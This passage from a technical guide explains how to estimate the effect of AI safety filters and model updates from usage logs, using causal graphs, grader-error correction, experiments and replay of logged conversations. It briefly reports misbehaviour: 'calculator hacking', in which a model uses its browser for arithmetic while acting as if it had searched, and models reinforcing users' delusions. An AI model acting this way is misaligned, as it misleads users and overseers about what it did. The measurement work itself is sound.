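An analyst who used the same multiple for both groups would find a cut of about 80% whatever the multiple was. The result would look robust, but only because the analyst never considered that retention might depend on the filter. The analyst should choose which assumptions to vary by looking at the arrows into the response indicator, especially any from the mitigation itself.

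The analyst can also calculate the point at which the effect disappears. With the unfiltered rate at its minimum of 9%, the filter would be useless in this tier only if violations were at least 2.1 times as common in the filtered conversations that were deleted as in those that were retained. Someone who knows the retention code can judge whether that is plausible.

Unmeasured confounding requires a different calculation, even when the log is complete. The *E-value* is the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an estimated effect. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it equals RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes the reciprocal, so 0.50 becomes 2 and the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4.

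So within each tier, hostile intent could explain the whole apparent benefit if, for example, it made violations at least 3.4 times as likely and was at least 3.4 times as common without the filter as with it. One association can be weaker if the other is stronger, because associations of strength a and b can produce a bias of at most ab/(a + b − 1). If hostile users are ten times as likely to draw out a violation, hostile intent would need to be only 2.25 times as common without the filter as with it. An E-value of 3.4 is therefore less reassuring for a usage log than it might be in a study of diet.

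Developers usually apply a filter to the conversations that worry them most, which would make hostile users more common in filtered conversations than in unfiltered ones. The filter's true benefit would then be larger than the estimate. The E-value is most relevant when the imbalance runs the other way, either because the developer started with trusted customers or because hostile users have learned to avoid the filter.

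### The dispute over assumed graphs

All these methods still depend on someone's judgement about which arrows are plausible. This has led economists to dispute whether graphs are a good basis for causal claims. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, argues that finding a credible graph is the main difficulty, and that working out what it identifies is much easier. Arguing that an arrow exists is usually simple, but persuading an audience that one does not exist is far harder.

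Imbens uses one of Pearl's examples, a graph about soil fumigation, eelworms (a crop pest), birds and crop yield. The graph has no arrow from birds to yield, although birds might eat the seeds, and none from fumigation to birds, although fumigation might affect their food. Imbens also quotes the economist Jason Abaluck, who considers it "insane" to base conclusions on a graph with 100 variables, because nobody could check the analysis. Economists tend to prefer a small set of familiar research designs whose weaknesses they understand.

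The front-door formula attracts particular suspicion because it requires that nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome. Imbens points out that no study design can guarantee this. In Pearl's example of smoking, tar and lung cancer, a hazardous workplace might violate the assumption by affecting both tar and cancer. Imbens grants that graphs can express assumptions clearly and help with complicated models, but notes that their advocates have produced few convincing real applications.

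Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, concedes "much truth" in the complaint about applications, but blames economists' refusal to use graphs. In epidemiology, by contrast, graphs have become a common language. Pearl defends graphs mainly on the grounds that they let researchers communicate their assumptions and test the implications. Even familiar designs often require control variables, and without a graph it is hard to tell which ones will reduce bias and which will create it.

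The running example supports Pearl on this point. An analyst who "controls for account risk" without drawing a graph still assumes that the filter does not affect the tier. Leaving out the graph only makes it harder for a colleague who knows the rating system to notice the mistake.

But Imbens's criticism applies strongly to the arrows that involve users. He notes that researchers can rule out effects more easily in the physical sciences than in the social sciences, where people act deliberately. A usage log reflects both software and people's choices. A developer can justify omitting an arrow from country to filter by pointing to a line of code. The developer has no comparable evidence that a blocked user will not rephrase the request, open another account or go elsewhere. A back-door estimate that depends mainly on the assignment code is therefore more credible than a front-door estimate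 that depends on how users respond to refusals, even if an identification algorithm accepts both.

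## Labelling errors, and what a reported reduction shows

The recorded outcomes can be wrong even when the causal graph is right and the log is complete. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so developers usually have a language model label them, and the model makes mistakes. The examples so far have treated every recorded label as correct.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of true violations that it labels as violations. Its *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it labels as harmless, so one minus the specificity is its false-alarm rate. If π is the true violation rate, then

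measured rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposed using it for language-model graders.

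Suppose a filter halves the violation rate from 0.10% to 0.05%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The table shows the expected results for a million conversations under each setting.

| Filter | True violations | Violations caught | False alarms | Graded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 0.190% |
| on | 500 | 450 | 1,000 | 0.145% |

The filter appears to cut violations by 24% instead of 50% because the grader produces about 1,000 false alarms, which the filter does not reduce. The grader also misses a tenth of violations, but it does so under both settings, so the misses alone would not change the ratio. Putting the graded rates into the formula recovers the true rates of 0.10% and 0.05%.

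Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a sample of content every day. They normally report the uncorrected rate, and apply the formula when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example above, the false-alarm rate is more than half the measured rate. They add that false alarms at Pinterest are rarely benign and usually involve borderline material, so a fall in false alarms may itself be a small improvement, though not the one the developer set out to measure.

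Low sensitivity matters more when the developer wants the rate itself. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader that caught roughly a fifth of the defects in AI agents that handle transactions. By the paper's rough calculation, if such a grader reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. If the grader reports none, no formula can recover the true rate.

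### When the mitigation changes the grader's errors

The correction above used the same pair of error rates for both filter settings. But a mitigation can change how responses look, and therefore how often the grader mislabels them.

Suppose a developer retrains a model and the true violation rate stays at 0.10%. The new model phrases harmless answers more carefully, so fewer of them trigger false alarms and the grader's specificity rises from 99.9% to 99.95%. The graded rate falls from 0.190% to 0.140%, so the retraining appears to cut violations by 26% when it has not reduced them at all.

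Correcting for the grader's errors can make this worse. If the analyst measured the grader's error rates before the launch and applies them to both periods, the corrected rates are 0.10% before the launch and 0.044% after it, a 56% reduction.

A mitigation that works could produce the same two graded rates as the useless retraining, so the graded labels alone can't distinguish them. Suppose a filter halves violations but blocks only those the grader would have caught, perhaps because the two use similar models. Of every million conversations, 500 still contain a violation, and the grader catches 400 of them, so its sensitivity has fallen to 80%. With 1,000 false alarms, the graded rate is again 0.140%.

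*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. One grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the interval no longer wrongly excluded zero, but it ran from −64 to +53 points.

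Fiedler recommends reporting J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) and checking whether it differs between the models. This check is too coarse when violations are rare. In the useless retraining, J is about 0.90 both before and after, and a change of 0.0005 produced the false 26% cut.

Graders also make errors that nobody anticipated. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on a set of difficult prompts, the model scored only 86.8% for avoiding hateful content. The company traced the score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations. If the share of translation requests had changed between two months of live traffic, the same grading error would have looked like a change in the model.

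### Using a human-checked sample

To learn the grader's error rates, people have to label some of the same conversations. The true label is then another variable with missing values, recorded only for the conversations people checked. The grader's label is recorded for every conversation and serves as an auxiliary variable. If the developer chooses which conversations to check using only recorded facts, such as the grader's label, the account tier and the filter setting, the true labels are MAR and multiple imputation can fill in the missing ones.

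It makes sense to start human checks with the flagged conversations. In the filter example, suppose people check a random 500 of them under each setting. They would find real violations in about 47% with the filter off and 31% with it on. Multiplying these shares by the graded rates gives violation rates of 0.090% and 0.045%. This is the correct 50% cut, with a 95% interval from about 40% to 58%, so a thousand human labels are enough to remove most of the distortion.

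As before, the imputation model has to include the filter setting. An analyst who pools the two samples would find that about 39% of flags are real. Multiplying both graded rates by that same share leaves the estimated cut at 24%, the same as if nobody had checked any flags.

The same check distinguishes between the two explanations for a graded rate of 0.140%. After the useless retraining, 64% of flags would be real, and the rate of detected violations would not have changed. With the filter that resembles the grader, 29% of flags would be real, and the rate of detected violations would have fallen by 56%. This is more than the true fall of 50% because the remaining violations are harder for the grader to spot.

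Counting the violations the grader missed takes much more work. With the filter off, about 100 violations are spread among 998,000 unflagged conversations. People who checked a random 10,000 of these would find one on average, and finding one is consistent with anything from 3 to 560 missed violations per million unflagged conversations.

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human labels and uses the grader to reduce chance error. Fiedler gives the formula for a version known as PPI++:

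estimate = violation rate in checked sample + λ × (graded rate in whole log − graded rate in checked sample)

Suppose people check 10,000 random unfiltered conversations and find 13 violations, a rate of 0.13%. The grader flagged 25 of the same conversations, or 0.25%, but only 0.19% of the whole log, so the sample happens to contain too many suspicious conversations. The method corrects for this using a weight, λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here λ is about 0.47, which lowers the estimate to 0.10%. With a very poor grader, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would rest almost entirely on the human labels.

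*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a closely related method that is more like imputation. The method predicts the true label from the grader's label for every conversation, averages the predictions, and adds the average prediction error in the human-checked sample. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found both methods more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

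Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for a different reason. It stays valid when the checked sample and the log contain different proportions of violations. In the filter example, the share of flags that are real falls from 47% to 31% only because violations become rarer; sensitivity and specificity do not change. A developer could therefore reuse old human labels with Rogan–Gladen but not with the other methods. This works only if the grader's errors depend solely on the true label, and a retrained model is quite likely to break that condition. Collecting new human labels both with and without a mitigation is a safer way to judge it.

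Rogan–Gladen also needs many labels when violations are rare. Lee and colleagues give a variance formula that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. For the million unfiltered conversations, with 100 human-checked violations and 10,000 human-checked harmless responses, the formula gives a standard error of 0.036 percentage points on a rate of 0.10%. Nearly all of that error comes from uncertainty about specificity. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take nearly 190,000 human-checked harmless responses.

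Small samples of human-checked labels are adequate only for common outcomes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 human-checked pairs to correct a model that judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model's false-alarm rate was 3 in 94, or 3.2%, so the paper sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate is below that. The same rule would set every graded rate in the filter example to zero.

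The choice of conversations to check matters as well as the number. Dobi and colleagues point out that a convenient validation set gives misleading error rates if the grader does worse on risky or widely seen content. They draw the human-checked sample by the same random design as the main one, which oversamples risky content and then weights each item to correct for this. If error rates in a usage log differ between high-risk and low-risk accounts, the analyst has to correct the violation rate in each tier before applying the back-door formula.

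All these methods treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. That assumption is optimistic for some kinds of harm, including harm to mental health.

### OpenAI's October 2025 report

OpenAI's October 2025 report on sensitive conversations estimated that ChatGPT's responses in live traffic fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often. The report also gives results from hard test sets and from clinicians, with different baselines. The test-set reductions below are calculated from the reported pass rates.

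| Topic | Live traffic, against August GPT-5 | Hard test set, against August GPT-5 | Clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

OpenAI attributes the reductions seen in live traffic for psychosis and emotional reliance to a model update. For suicide and self-harm, it says the reduction came as it rolled out "additional safeguards and the improved model", so the 65% figure covers both changes together. The report gives no separate estimate for the hotlines, break reminders or rerouting. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the model update to 3 October and the earlier version to 15 August.

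Rerouting complicates the comparison even for the model alone. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends conversations showing signs of acute distress to reasoning models or, for users of GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model, to GPT-5 Instant. The router can alter which conversations GPT-5 Instant receives, and this is the model that the October update changed. Suppose a model answers 10,000 sensitive conversations and falls short in 20% of them. If the router then adds 10,000 milder ones, in which the same model falls short 8% of the time, its overall rate drops to 14%, a 30% cut, even though the model has not improved.

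OpenAI does not say whether the August and October versions ever ran side by side on live traffic. If everyone switched on 3 October, the date completely determines the model version, so positivity fails and the estimate depends on users' behaviour staying the same across the two periods.

Deciding which conversations count as sensitive is a second labelling problem. Raicu, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania would be about 560,000 people. Such signs appear in only 0.01% of messages. At that rate, even if a detector had a specificity of 99.995%, about half of the messages it flagged would be false positives. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect enough real cases.

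False alarms of this kind need not distort the reported reduction. If both versions of the model answer the wrongly flagged conversations well, and real cases make up the same share of flagged conversations for both, both failure rates shrink by the same factor. But if that share fell from 60% to 40%, the failure rate would fall by a third even if the model failed just as often on real cases. This could happen if the detector reads the model's replies as well as the user's messages, because an older model that goes along with a delusion may produce a longer and more alarming conversation. The mitigation would then partly determine which conversations are flagged, and so which ones the analyst compares.

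OpenAI used the taxonomies that define a good response both to train the new model and to track its performance. A model trained this way might learn to match the taxonomy's wording and could then receive higher grades for the wording, as in the useless retraining but to a lesser degree.

The clinicians provide a check on this because they judged responses without the automated grader. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o gave. But they did not compare the October model with the August one, so their figures include any improvement GPT-5 had already made by August. OpenAI had earlier reported that GPT-5 gave non-ideal responses in mental-health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. Combined with the later 65% reduction, that would imply a cut of at least 74% relative to GPT-4o, far more than the 39% that clinicians found.

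The clinicians rated especially hard conversations, which may explain much of the gap. Their disagreements could also explain some of it. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician departs from the consensus independently and at a constant rate, that rate is between 13% and 18%. Suppose 30% of GPT-4o's responses and 8% of the new model's were truly undesirable, a reduction of 73%. Clinicians who were wrong 15% of the time would report 36% and 21%, a reduction of 43%.

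OpenAI built the hard test sets around cases where its existing models did badly. A new model with different weaknesses would do better on such sets even if it were no better overall, so results on these sets probably overstate the update's improvement.

**What OpenAI did not publish.** For live traffic, OpenAI's report gives no absolute failure rates, sample sizes, measurement dates or confidence intervals. It also omits two items on Fiedler's checklist for reporting graded results: the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and whether anyone corrected for them. It doesn't describe which conversations were available for measurement, and retention rules and privacy settings could have excluded some of the most sensitive ones. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not explaining in detail how it identified problematic exchanges and for not committing to regular updates. OpenAI warned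 that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones".

The report is nonetheless good evidence that the model's responses improved. All nine comparisons in the table point the same way, and they don't all use the same grader or the same set of conversations. For grading false alarms alone to produce the 65% cut, at least 65% of the failures recorded for the August model would have to be false alarms. That is easy to imagine when failures are one in a thousand, but less so among difficult conversations, where failures are presumably much more common. The size of the improvement and the share due to the model are far less certain, and an outsider can't work out either from the published figures.

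### Later reports

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported results from live A/B tests. This is a better design because different users get different models during the same period, so a change in traffic over time can't explain the difference. GPT-5.1 Instant looked slightly better than the October model on mental health, about the same on self-harm and worse on emotional reliance, all with low statistical confidence. OpenAI says the confidence is low because bad responses are extremely rare and the tests were fairly small. The addendum describes these results only in words.

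OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports an absolute rate, estimating that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate the harassment policy, a violation rate of 0.0466%. OpenAI made the estimate before release by having the model answer recent conversations from real users. The estimate covers the model alone, and OpenAI expects fewer violations in practice because other safeguards also operate. The estimate is probably less precise than its four decimal places suggest. If only 0.02% of compliant outputs were wrongly labelled as violations, those errors would account for more than 40% of the measured violations.

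After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues compared such predictions with the rates in live traffic. Across three releases, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, although one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. They used the same automated graders before and after release, so false alarms that occurred in both sets of conversations would make the predictions look accurate. Their results therefore show that OpenAI can forecast how often its graders will flag misbehaviour, but not necessarily how often misbehaviour occurs.

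The paper discloses more than the October report about which records it used. It covers only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and excludes Temporary Chats, business traffic and conversations with attached files. If the October figures had the same exclusions, that would be a serious limitation, because someone in a mental-health crisis might well choose a Temporary Chat.

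Successive reports are still difficult to compare. The blogger thezvi observed in *GPT-5.6* that many measurements in OpenAI's July 2026 system card were incompatible with those in earlier cards because the methods had changed.

Other published results come from tests rather than live traffic. Anthropic has described its safeguards for conversations about suicide and self-harm and reported how Claude performs on a range of evaluations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open test set built with more than 80 mental-health experts. In August 2026 the evaluator Transluce published an independent study of 77 model variants from several developers, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

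Transluce gave every model the same 157 simulated users, so neither a change in users nor a router can account for the difference. It also validated its automated graders partly against human labels. This supports the view that newer models handle such conversations much better. But many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, and Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, without the safeguards that ordinary chatbot users would have had. The study therefore can't provide the missing figure for how much OpenAI's October update changed what happened in live traffic.

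## Experiments and other designs that rely less on the graph

A randomised experiment gives the true effect to compare an estimate against, whereas a negative control or a sensitivity analysis can only indicate that the estimate may be biased. In advertising, social media and medicine, researchers have studied the same question with both an experiment and ordinary records, and measured the gap between the results.

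### How close observational estimates come

Some advertisers on Facebook run experiments in which a random control group cannot see their ad. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, set aside the control groups from 663 of these experiments and tried to recover each ad's effect by comparing, among the remaining users, those who saw the ad with those who did not. They adjusted for more than 5,000 recorded features, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of how each user would respond.

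They used matching, which compares users who had a similar estimated chance of seeing the ad, and double machine learning, which also predicts the outcome and limits the bias that flexible prediction models can introduce. The table shows the median *lift*, the percentage by which the ad raised the outcome among people who saw it.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
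| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

In the version published in 2023, the estimate for a typical experiment missed the true lift by 62 percentage points for purchases and by more than 100 for the steps before purchase. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon et al., 2019) had found much the same with fewer experiments and simpler methods. In half of its 15 experiments, every method was off by a factor of three.

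Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook's software holds an auction each time it has an ad slot to fill, and Facebook does not usually store the information that decided the auction. AI developers who hope to find every confounder in their assignment code could face the same problem, because the code is of little use to an analyst without a record of its inputs at the time of assignment. If a service applies a filter according to a risk score that changes by the hour, the log has to include the score from when the conversation began. A filter that depends only on a stored account tier is much easier to analyze.

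The errors were smaller for campaigns where few people would have bought without the ad, but studies of rare violations can't count on the same benefit. Rarity did not help in Eckles and Bakshy (2017), *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, which studied whether Facebook users share a link because a friend has shared it. In the experiment, Facebook withheld some friends' posts at random. Users shared a link 0.130% of the time if they saw a friend's post and 0.019% of the time if Facebook withheld it, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

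Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the random control group with 677 million ordinary cases in which a user had not seen a friend share the link.

| Adjusted for | Estimated ratio | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.4 | 231% |
| All basic facts about the user, such as activity and number of friends | 20.0 | 195% |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 | 31% |
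| All of these, and past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 | 10% |

Most of the improvement came from adjusting for one variable, a person's past sharing of articles from the same newspaper. Someone who often shares a newspaper's articles is likely to have friends who do so too, and past sharing captures this far better than age or gender.

For a usage log, the closest equivalent is the number of earlier violations of the same kind from the same account. Developers can count these for established accounts, but attackers often open new ones, and a new jailbreak has no history. Eckles and Bakshy give the same warning about new or rare behaviours. They used six months of history. To do the same, a service that erases unflagged text after 30 days would need to have kept the counts.

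Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) made a similar comparison in medicine. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, they tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using insurance claims. For each trial they wrote a protocol in advance, selected patients who would have qualified, and matched the two treatment groups on more than 100 characteristics. The correlation between the trial results and the database results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design they could copy closely and 0.53 for the others, although they made this division after seeing the results.

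These were favourable conditions. Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials that claims data seemed able to reproduce, and most compared one drug with another, so everyone in the study had a doctor who had decided to treat them. Three of the emulations used a much cheaper class of drug in place of a placebo, and its users probably differed in income. In one of these, which emulated a trial of a diabetes drug, the true hazard ratio was 1.00, meaning the drug had no effect on the rate of heart problems and strokes. The raw database comparison gave 0.65 and the adjusted one 0.81, so adjustment removed only about half of the bias. An AI developer could get closer to the favourable case by comparing two versions of a filter on similar traffic than by comparing filtered accounts with accounts it never thought worth filtering.

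The study also tested negative controls and outcomes the drugs were known to affect. Of these 35 checks, 29 came out as expected. Five of the six emulations that failed a check still agreed well with their trials, so a failed check is a reason to look for bias but does not prove that the main estimate is wrong.

Agreement was weaker across a wider set of studies. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 pairs of trials and emulations and found a correlation of 0.58 between their results, or 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation copied the trial more closely. It also describes *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, which reanalysed the 2023 study and traced much of the disagreement to three features of the trials that claims data could not reproduce. One was treatment that began in hospital.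 Insurance claims do not record drugs given there, so the database studies could include only patients who survived to discharge. A usage log has the same defect if it starts recording an account only after the filter has let a request through, because users who gave up at the first refusal never appear.

### Holdbacks and staged rollouts

In a *randomised holdback*, the developer switches the filter on for most accounts and leaves it off for a small group chosen at random. Randomisation removes every arrow into the filter from account risk, user intent or anything else, including arrows that nobody thought to draw. The difference between the two groups' raw violation rates therefore measures the filter's effect.

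A *staged rollout* gives everyone the mitigation eventually but randomises the order. Suppose a developer adds a filter to a random quarter of accounts each week. In the second week, a rival's price cut draws some hostile users away, and the violation rate among accounts without the filter falls from 1% to 0.8%. Among accounts with the filter, it is 0.4%. Comparing the filtered accounts before and after would give a reduction of 60%, but comparing the two groups in the same week gives the correct 50%. This comparison ends when the last accounts get the filter. To find out whether attackers learn to get round the filter over several months, the developer has to keep a small holdback of accounts without it.

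Randomising the filter does not remove the arrows into the response indicator. If a developer ran a perfect experiment in the running example but stored the results under retention rule C, the log would show violation rates of 1.4% with the filter and about 8% without it, an apparent cut of 82% when the true cut is 50%.

Users who switch accounts in response to the filter also remain a problem. In the earlier example, blocked users opened new accounts, so filtering half of the traffic raised the violation rate in the unfiltered half from 1% to 1.3%. The developer could detect this spillover by also randomising coverage across regions, for example by filtering half of the traffic in some regions and a tenth in others. If users behaved the same way, the unfiltered rate would be about 1.03% in the low-coverage regions. Provided that users stay within their region, the difference between the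 two unfiltered rates can only come from chance or spillover.

**How many conversations it takes.** For two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number of conversations needed in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the violation rates without and with the mitigation. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To detect a fall from 0.05% to 0.025%, the developer needs about 94,000 conversations in each group, with 47 violations expected in the group without the mitigation and 23 or 24 in the group with it.

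Smaller effects require far more conversations. Detecting a cut of a tenth, from 0.05% to 0.045%, takes about 3 million per group. The developer also needs more conversations if it randomises accounts instead of single conversations, because one hostile user may produce several violations. With ten conversations per account and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within an account, the requirement rises from 94,000 per group to about 179,000. All of these conversations need violation labels, and the formula assumes that the labels are correct. OpenAI had this sample-size problem in its A/B tests of GPT-5.1 Instant, which compared rare failures in fairly small groups.

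*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) gives two reasons why randomised experiments on moderation are difficult. Leaving some users unmoderated means leaving up content that may harm other people, and malicious users could exploit the lack of moderation. The second concern is realistic for an AI service. If 5% of accounts have no filter, an attacker who opens 20 accounts has a 64% chance of getting at least one unfiltered account.

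The usual reply to the first concern is that nobody yet knows whether the measure works. A filter may block few real violations while refusing many legitimate questions, such as those from nurses about overdoses. A developer that never tests the filter may subject all users to these refusals indefinitely. This argument is weaker when laboratory tests have already shown a large benefit.

A staged rollout avoids much of the objection to withholding protection from some accounts if the developer could not have launched everywhere at once. Some accounts have to wait anyway, and choosing them at random leaves no more people unprotected than any other order would.

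The developer can also estimate how many violations the experiment would allow. With a 5% holdback, detecting a fall from 0.05% to 0.025% takes about 64,000 unfiltered conversations out of 1.3 million. These would contain about 32 violations, 16 of which the filter would have prevented. Allowing 16 more insulting replies may be acceptable to learn whether the filter works, but allowing 16 more sets of usable instructions for a biological weapon would not be. For harms of that kind, a developer should look for a design that leaves nobody unprotected, such as giving every account at least the existing filter and randomising only an addition to it.

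To make the holdback harder to exploit, the developer can keep it secret, assign linked accounts together, and exclude accounts that are new or already under suspicion. But the experiment then does not measure the effect on the excluded accounts, which may be the ones that matter most.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

Many filters act when a classifier's score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, a request that scores 0.81 triggers the filter and one that scores 0.79 does not, though the two are probably much alike. *Regression discontinuity* compares cases just above and just below the threshold. This comes close to a small randomised experiment, without removing the filter from anyone who would otherwise have had it. The method suits deterministic rules that violate positivity.

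Horta Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement, using 412 million comments that adults in the United States posted between June and August 2022. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so readers had to change a setting to see them. If a comment scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned its writer.

The thresholds did not fully determine what happened. Users could report a comment that scored below the line, and other systems could spare one above it. In this "fuzzy" version of the design, the effect is

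(jump in the outcome at the threshold) / (jump in the probability of treatment at the threshold)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20% to 70% and lowers the writer's later rule-breaking from 0.23 to 0.17 comments a week. The threshold changed whether a comment was deleted in only half of cases, so the effect of a deletion is −0.06/0.5, or −0.12 comments a week.

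That is close to the real result. Among users with no recent violations, a deletion led to 0.12 fewer hidden or deleted comments over the next seven days, compared with an average of 0.23 just below the threshold. After 28 days the reduction was 0.19, while any effect on how much these users posted had become too small to detect. Deletion also improved other people's behaviour in the same discussion if it had 20 or fewer comments so far. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anyone's later behaviour.

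These outcomes include how users react after encountering the safety measure, which the filter estimates in earlier sections leave out. An AI developer could copy the design by testing whether users whose requests scored just above the threshold commit fewer violations in the following week than users whose requests scored just below it.

The answer would apply only near the threshold. Requests there are borderline, and a filter might have little effect on them while stopping nearly all of the blatant ones. At Facebook, comments just below the deletion threshold were already eligible for hiding, so the study measured the added effect of deletion over hiding and could not compare deletion with doing nothing.

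Chatbot users can also undermine the comparison more easily than people commenting on Facebook. A blocked user can immediately reword a request and keep trying until it passes, so requests just below the threshold may come disproportionately from people who were just blocked. An unusual cluster of scores right below the threshold would suggest this. The problem is smaller if the analysis uses only each user's first request near the threshold, as the Facebook study used each user's first comment.

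Retention rules can create a second jump at the cutoff. If a block leads the developer to store more of an account's later conversations, the log will contain more of that account's violations. The filter could then appear to worsen users' behavior even if it improved it. Before trusting the comparison, the analyst should check that the share of later conversations with a label is the same on both sides of the cutoff.

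### Replaying logged conversations

A developer can also test a new model on old prompts. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next response. A grader labelled the responses, and the researchers used the share with each kind of misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. The previous section compared these forecasts with live traffic.

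The July 2026 study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Besides the exclusions described earlier, such as Temporary Chats and business traffic, the main analysis leaves out OpenAI employees and the coding tool Codex.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual test set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Replay predicted the size of the changes less well. Hateful content rose from 11 to 38 responses per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but in replay it rose only from 12 to 20.

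For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared replay with a simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. Replay was closer for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Many rates barely changed, and for those, errors in the replay reduced accuracy more than assuming no change did. Replay was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay can therefore help a developer judge whether a mitigation has made a large difference, but a small predicted change may be an artefact.

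The worst forecast, the 21-fold miss mentioned earlier, was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues then replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, which ruled out outdated prompts as a source of error. Most of the error remained, which suggested that it came from differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that without such differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

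The natural way to estimate a mitigation's effect is to replay the same prompts twice with the same software, once with the mitigation and once without, and compare the results. The next table shows how this changes the causal graph.

| Arrow | What happens to it in a replay |
|---|---|
| From account risk or intent to the mitigation | Removed, because every prompt goes to both versions |
| From the date to violations | Removed, because both versions get prompts from the same period |
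| From the response to whether its label is missing | Removed, if the developer grades every new response |
| From the user's choices to whether the conversation is in the log | Remains, so deleted and private chats are still missing |
| From the response to the user's next message | Cut, although it carries part of the effect |
| From the mitigation to who uses the service, and how | Cut, although it carries part of the effect |

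As the last two rows show, an old log cannot contain users' reactions to a new filter, and the earlier turns of each conversation come from a user talking to the old model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in preliminary tests, but the result could differ for a mitigation that provokes users more than a routine model update does. Replay measures the direct effect on the next response to the same requests, so a holdback or rollout is needed to measure effects that depend on how users react.

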